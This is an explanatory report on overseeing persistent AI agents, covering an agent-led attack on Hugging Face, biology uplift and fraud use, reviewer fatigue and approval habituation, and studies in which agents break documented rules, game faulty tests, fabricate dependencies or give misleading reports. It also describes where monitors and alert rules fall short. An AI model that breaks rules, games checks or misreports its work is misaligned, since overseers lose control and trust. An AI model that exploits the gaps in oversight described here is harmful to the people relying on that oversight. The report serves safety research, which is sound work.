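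Labour is therefore the main limit, and the syndicates already get around it by using the forced labour of trafficked people. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards described using ChatGPT daily to polish, translate and draft messages, but none reported that an agent had taken over the whole job of building trust. The main reason they gave was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model. So agents would add little to the persistence these syndicates already get from their workers, though they would make the work harder for the police to raid and, if prices fell, cheaper to expand. A lone fraudster without captive workers has more to gain, but he would still need the skill to get the money at the end, a stage the syndicates entrust only to their best people.

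### When the work needs hands

An AI assistant can answer questions all day, but a person still has to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants attempted tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and could repeat each task as often as they liked. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading language models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off.

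Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, so few had given up. They struggled to work out what to do and to do it correctly by hand. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show techniques that text can only describe. On one task the models often gave wrong answers, and asking again didn't help people who couldn't tell that the answers were wrong.

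The models seemed to help people grow cells. Of the people who had them, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those who didn't (p = 0.059). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. If the effect is real, the models helped by making each attempt better rather than by making more attempts possible. Among people with models, those who used them more were not significantly more likely to succeed at this task, but that comparison is weak because people who are struggling may ask more questions.

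The trial can't rule out a substantial effect. So few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Newer models may give fewer wrong answers, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

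Still, the trial shows why persistence matters less here than in hacking. An agent can attack a website a thousand times in an afternoon, but a person who must wait several days to learn whether an experiment worked can repeat it only a few times in eight weeks. The trial also provided the laboratory and the materials. Someone planning harm would have to obtain both, and suppliers or colleagues might notice. Machines that carried out experiments on an agent's instructions would remove the need for a person to do the lab work, but someone would still have to obtain the materials.

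### Who gains more from cheap effort

Defenders can use tireless agents too. After the attack, Hugging Face had to make sense of thousands of actions. At five minutes each, one analyst would need about 37 working weeks to read 17,600 of them. The company grouped them into about 6,280 clusters and used AI models to decipher most of the commands the attackers had encrypted. David Mytton, who runs the security company Arcjet, writes in an SC Media column that Hugging Face rebuilt the timeline in hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also credits AI with first detecting the attack, by picking out related signals from the everyday noise in the company's security data.

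Safeguards against misuse hindered the defenders. SC Media reports that the commercial models Hugging Face tried first restricted its analysis because the evidence was full of real attack code. OpenAI had switched off its models' safeguards for the test, so for a time the attackers had fewer restrictions than the investigators. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers, and advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

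Reconstructing an attack in hours limits the damage and helps prevent the next one, but it doesn't stop an attack that has already succeeded. To raise d, agents have to read the records while the attack is under way, and somebody or something has to act on what they find. The agents' mistakes are also a bigger problem for defenders, who may shut out a legitimate customer because of a false alarm, than for attackers, who only have to try again after a false lead.

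Whether the search for flaws favors the attacker or the defender depends on how thorough both are. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and each side independently has a probability a of finding any given flaw. If the defender fixes everything he finds in time, the attacker is left with an average of 20a(1 − a) flaws that only he has found. This average is 1.8 when each side finds 10% of the flaws, 5 when each finds half, and 1.8 again when each finds 90%. Making the search easier for both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. If both use the same model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which leaves the attacker fewer.

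Defenders have some advantages over attackers. They can search their own code with full knowledge of how it is meant to work, and they can keep trying after a failure without being shut out. OpenAI recommends that organisations have agents attack their own systems continuously, because a later change can reopen a gap that was already closed. ARTEMIS's search of a university network shows what such testing can find.

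But a fix protects only the systems that receive it. If nobody updates a computer, the attacker in the example can use every flaw he finds, which is 18 out of 20 when he finds 90%. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, October 2025), Schneier, Adkins and Evron suggested that AI might add to the advantage attackers already have, because organisations could no longer count on having time to install fixes. They also imagined networks that find and repair their own flaws without waiting for the software's maker, and described all of this as speculation.

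Defenders will probably benefit unevenly. WordPress could push a fix to its users automatically, and a large company can pay for agents to test its network every night. A small hospital with old equipment and no security staff gets neither benefit, and it may have been safe until now mainly because no attacker thought it was worth a week of work.

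## Supervising a worker that does not tire

A human employee goes home at the end of the day, which limits how much work his manager has to check. A persistent agent can keep working all night, and each action adds to the record that someone may have to read in the morning. The manager's attention doesn't grow with the record, and it starts to fade within the first half-hour of monotonous monitoring.

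### The reading load

Suppose an organisation runs an agent 100 times a day and each run makes 41 tool calls, the median for persistent agents in *Unfinished-Bench*. At 30 seconds a call, checking one day's work takes about 34 hours. That would take more than four people reading for eight hours without a break, or about nine if they alternate half an hour of reading with half an hour away from it. At 22 calls per run, the median without persistence, checking would take about 18 hours.

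Thirty seconds per call is also an optimistic estimate of review time. The median transcript of a persistent run was 169 kilobytes, compared with 74 without persistence. At six characters a word, 169 kilobytes is about 28,000 words. Reading that takes nearly two hours, but 41 calls at 30 seconds each allow only 20 minutes. If one run in a hundred contains a violation, reviewers skimming at that pace would encounter about one bad run every 34 hours, far less often than signals appeared in Mackworth's clock test.

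### What people do with approval requests

Most products have the agent ask for approval before certain actions, so that no one has to read everything. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical systems, one that sends its reviewer five requests a day and one that sends 500. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer is tired and used to clicking "Approve", so he may approve a dangerous one.

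Real users describe something similar. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looked at people who review code written by agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% came to approve more and 35% less. Better code could explain the shift towards approval, but the effort reviewers put into their comments suggested they were also scrutinising the code less. A habit that builds up over many reviews probably won't disappear after a half-hour break the way the vigilance decrement does.

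Some users turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, some of them among the 80, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The reports cover only cases of damage, so they don't show how often automatic approval leads to it.

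Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users still supervise, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action.

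Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of interruptions, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Anthropic's list of reasons doesn't include rule-breaking, although some of the corrections may have concerned it. The interruptions are therefore better evidence that users notice when work goes badly than that they notice when an agent exceeds its authority.

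Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An agent that asks at the right moments saves its supervisor from having to notice the problem, but Anthropic says it can't guarantee that timing.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of active supervision than it looks. Anthropic counts interruptions per turn, so if experienced users' turns last nearly twice as long, those users interrupt no more often per minute. The accounts were all less than five months old, and someone who completed 750 sessions in that time may have been more enthusiastic about automation from the start. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so the figures are little evidence of how people supervise an agent overnight.

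### Silent, trusting and questioning users

Lee and colleagues tested how a user's behaviour affects a persistent agent. They wrote three operations tasks, each impossible without breaking a documented rule. In one, the agent has to bring a store of records below a size limit, but deleting all the records it's allowed to isn't enough, and the rest are under a legal hold. In another, it has to release a new program version that the release manager hasn't approved. In the third, it has to send a partner a customer list that includes people whose data the privacy policy doesn't allow it to share. In each task, the agent could follow the rule by stopping and reporting back.

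Four models worked on these tasks under six conditions, with 48 runs per model in each condition. Two conditions had no user, one with persistence prompts and one without. The other four had persistence prompts and a simulated user, who sent a message whenever the agent finished a step of its plan or tried to stop. The table shows the share of runs with a violation, separately for the three open models (GLM-4.7-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-20b) and for the commercial model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

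| Condition | User's message | Three open models | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user, no persistence prompts | None | 38.9% | 0% |
| No user, persistence prompts | None | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| Silent user | A note that the user has not responded | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Assenting user | Permission to continue | 48.6% | 6.2% |
| Delegating user | An expression of trust and a request to keep going | 65.3% | 6.2% |
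| Questioning user | A question about whether the agent is confident, and why | 41.7% | 2.1% |

With no user present, the persistence prompts raised the violation rate across all four models from 29.2% to 58.3%. In the open models, a user who expressed trust barely lowered the rate compared with no user, while one who asked for reasons brought it almost back to its level without the prompts. The questions didn't make the agents less capable. On a separate set of optimisation problems, agents scored 76.5 with a questioning user and an average of 76.0 with the other three kinds of user.

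Lee and colleagues conclude that violations stay high whenever the user is quiet. For the open models, the results clearly show this only when the user delegates. The violation rate with a silent user was within six points of the rate with a questioning user, a difference of eight runs in 144, which could be chance. Most of the improvement over having no user therefore came with any message at all, even a note that nobody had answered. Runs with a user also paused for sign-off before the agent's first change to a file or database, and that pause may have made some agents reconsider. Expressions of trust seem to have undone most of this improvement.

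The effect of questions also depended on the task. On the record store, the open models broke the rule in 66.7% of runs when the user delegated and 20.8% when the user questioned them. On the customer list, the rate was 33.3% with both kinds of user. The models released the unapproved program in 34 of the 48 runs (70.8%) in which the user questioned them.

A script supplied all the users' messages. The user who asked questions gave approval after any answer, so the fall in violations didn't depend on anyone judging the agent's reasons. A real user might prevent more violations by challenging weak answers, or fewer by getting bored and no longer asking.

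Lee and colleagues also tested a substitute for the user's questions. They told agents working without a user to keep a scratchpad of what they were doing, why, and which file, result or instruction each decision relied on. The scratchpad cut violations from 51.4% to 35.4%, while a user who asked questions cut them to 25.0%. These results aren't comparable with the 68.8% and 41.7% above because they come from a different group of models, which can be identified from the published rates as Gemma, gpt-oss-20b and Luna.

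The average hides large differences between models. Luna's rate fell from 27.1% to 2.1%, as low as with a questioning user. Gemma's rate, inferred from the totals, fell from 72.9% to 50%. gpt-oss-20b's rate stayed at 54.2%, although it wrote the scratchpad in every run. An instruction to write down reasons is easy enough to try with any agent, but a well-kept scratchpad doesn't mean the agent is following the rules.

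### An accepted way to report failure

Agents in an impossible situation may break a rule partly because they have no good alternative. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes of the attack. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested whether providing an exit helps. She gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty tests that could reject a correct solution. Some agents had a tool for reporting the fault, some had a written policy against cheating, and some had both.

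| Condition | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool only | 15.0% |
| Policy only | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

With both, six of the eight models never cheated, and the two that did were Gemini models. The agents solved about as many problems as before (52.5%, compared with 50.6%) at about the same cost. Having an exit doesn't fully explain the tool's effect, because its instructions also said that reporting was always better than gaming the tests.

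*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) tested the same measures on two software installations that were impossible to complete. With only the reporting tool or only the policy, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.5-Plus each cheated in all 16 runs. With both, Luna cheated in five and Qwen still cheated in all 16. Adding a rule that specifically forbade replacing a missing software component cut this to zero for Luna and two for Qwen. The rule worked less well without the reporting tool. So agents seem to need both a clear prohibition and a way to report when it stops them from finishing.

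An agent given an easy way to stop may stop too soon. Stopping early is already a common failure. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), in which agents handle long patient-advocacy cases, 71% of the 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent stopped with required work still open. Gomez did not see this in her experiment, where 153 of the 154 reports named the real fault. But she offered the reporting tool only on faulty problems, so her results can't show how often agents would report a fault where there was none. A developer who rewards agents in training for reporting impossible tasks would need to include plenty of hard but possible ones, or the agents could learn to report any difficult task as impossible.

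### Screening out impossible tasks

An operator could also avoid giving agents impossible tasks. This can be simple in an office. For example, if a payment needs two signatures, software can check for both before the agent starts.

Research tasks are harder to screen. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks, but that unreliable infrastructure and the scale of its training make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Even researchers who study impossible tasks include some by accident. *Truthgate* (2026), a study of cheating by coding agents, reports at least one defective task in the set that was meant to be sound.

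A test like ExploitGym has to include tasks beyond current models to show when a new model can do more, so removing every task that no model has solved would also defeat its purpose. An operator can keep these tasks and supervise them more closely. About a fifth of ExploitGym's tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and closely supervising those would have covered nearly all the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

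### Limits on time and tokens

A budget is the simplest stopping rule, and it works even when the agent would never stop by itself. OpenAI found that agents with very large reasoning budgets were mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, which is a reason to grant such budgets sparingly.

A limit on how long an agent works can stop it before it finishes a task it would have completed later. Agents solved some of AISI's security tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, so a limit of 10 million would have prevented those solutions. But some limits would sacrifice very little. When Lee and colleagues re-prompted agents up to six times on optimisation problems, the quality of the best solution rose from 0.65 to 0.78 on the researchers' normalised scale, and it had stopped rising by the fourth re-prompt. The last two re-prompts added work and risk without improving the solution. The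 researchers didn't measure violations after each re-prompt, so the safety gain from stopping at four is unknown.

A limit can't prevent violations that come early, and half of the violations that persistence added in *Unfinished-Bench* came before any re-prompt. The limit also has to cover the whole assignment, because otherwise the next run can continue from the last one's notes. Where the work is valuable, an agent that reaches the limit could ask a person for permission to continue instead of having its run ended. If one run in ten reached the limit, the organisation in the example would have ten requests a day, few enough for someone to consider each one properly.

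### Restating the rules

Long runs give an agent more time to lose track of its instructions. OpenAI trained its long-running model to remember them better. An operator who can't retrain a model can have the harness put the rules back into the context after each summary. This should prevent the kind of violation Ying and colleagues saw when a summary dropped the rules.

Repeating a rule won't by itself help with an agent that remembers the rule and overrides it, as most violators in *Unfinished-Bench* did. For such agents, how the instructions word the conflict may matter more. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents programming tasks in which the tests contradicted the specification. The instructions asked for code that followed the specification but also said that the work would be accepted when all tests passed. Adding one sentence that said which requirement took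 priority removed the cheating. In *Truthgate*, a single sentence also removed most of a model's cheating, with no measurable loss of honest work. A similar instruction did much less in Gomez's experiment, where the rate fell only from 23.6% to 16.9%, so operators should test the wording on the model they use.

A few sentences of rules take up very few tokens. Choosing which rules to include is harder, because a user may not know them all, and an agent that receives hundreds of them at every summary has less room for its work.

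### Monitors that read the whole run

A model can read every transcript without losing concentration. After the GitHub incident, OpenAI added a monitor that follows each run as it happens and looks for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the agent continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI wants the monitor to consider the whole trajectory because a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to a result that nobody would approve.

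OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before and missed only ones that OpenAI judged to be of low severity. It gives no figures for catches or false alarms, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. OpenAI also acknowledges that the monitor's first version interrupted users unnecessarily.

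False alarms determine how much work a monitor saves. Suppose that, in the example with 100 runs a day, a monitor catches 90% of the runs with a violation and also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The reviewers would get about six alerts a day, about one of them real. Reading those transcripts in full would take 11 hours, compared with 188 hours for all 100, and the monitor would miss a violation about once every ten days. But if each tool call has the same small chance of a false alarm, a run ten times as long would trigger at least one about 40% of the time. Longer runs therefore need a more accurate monitor to keep the reviewers' workload per run the same.

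Monitors also need a reliable record, so *Truthgate* recommends that operators never judge an agent by logs or tests that the agent can change. It also found that Claude models never mentioned their cheating unprompted in 52 cases, but that their responses to a final request to report anything the reader should know were highly informative. This is more encouraging than *Unfinished-Bench*, where agents' reports were often misleading, though an agent may be less forthcoming in a report meant to please its reader.

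### Alerts that someone can act on

An alarm is useful only if it reaches someone who will stop the run. After the June 2026 alert about ExploitGym agents, OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop the run.

OpenAI has since changed what happens when staff are unsure. According to its technical report, it now aims for monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The people paged can end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also building a way to stop runs automatically when nobody responds.

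Under this rule, uncertainty leads to a pause, whereas in June it led to the run continuing. The rule wastes some computing time and requires staff to be on call at night. A pause does little harm if the run can resume afterwards, but waiting an hour to pause can do a lot. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 17,600 actions in at most three days, and at that average pace agents would take more than 240 further actions in an hour.

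OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI expanded those monitors after the attack, when it knew what to look for. The June alert also shows that agents won't necessarily be stopped early even when there is an early warning.

Staff will take alerts more seriously if they get fewer of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's view that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the 4,100 daily calls in the example would include about 33 irreversible ones, and a reviewer could spend ten minutes on each in under six hours. However, a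 model has to do the sorting, and any dangerous action it misclassifies goes through without review. Anthropic argues that requiring human approval of every action slows work down without necessarily making it safer, and the evidence on habituation supports its case against such rules.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists measures that don't depend on the reviewer being alert at the time: breaks, rotation between tasks, separate roles, audits and planted test cases. Planted cases also keep reviewers from learning that nearly every request is harmless, but each one takes time from real work.

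### Who should ask the questions?

A person probably could not play the questioning user for long. With 100 runs a day and ten checkpoints in each, they would have to read 1,000 answers, which would take almost 17 hours at a minute each. Most answers would be satisfactory, so the person would learn to approve them without reading them, as people do with other requests.

But the user who asked the questions in the experiment was a script that approved every answer. A harness could send the same questions at every checkpoint for almost nothing, and the agent might still break fewer rules because it has to explain itself. It's less certain that the questions would work if the agent knew they came from software. *Truthgate* provides some evidence that they would, since announcing either an AI or a human reviewer removed most of the cheating. However, an agent might learn over repeated runs that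 any answer is accepted.

The operator would need a model to judge the answers, and that model can make the same mistakes as the agent. When Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read the Hugging Face transcripts, it tended to adopt the agents' point of view. A model from another developer might share fewer of the agent's mistakes, but the operator would have to send it confidential work.

A model also lacks a manager's authority and knowledge of the organisation. A manager can drop the task, extend the deadline or phone the person whose signature is missing, and any of these may remove the conflict pushing the agent towards a violation. If people stop reading agents' work altogether, they may lose the skill to judge it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this risk as a late stage of overloaded oversight.

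The two roles can be separated. Software can request the agent's reasons at every checkpoint, and a second model can forward to a person only the answers that cite no permission for a restricted action. That person decides these few cases and can stop the run. Lee and colleagues' experiment could test this arrangement if it labelled the questions as automatic and had real people decide the forwarded cases for a full working day.
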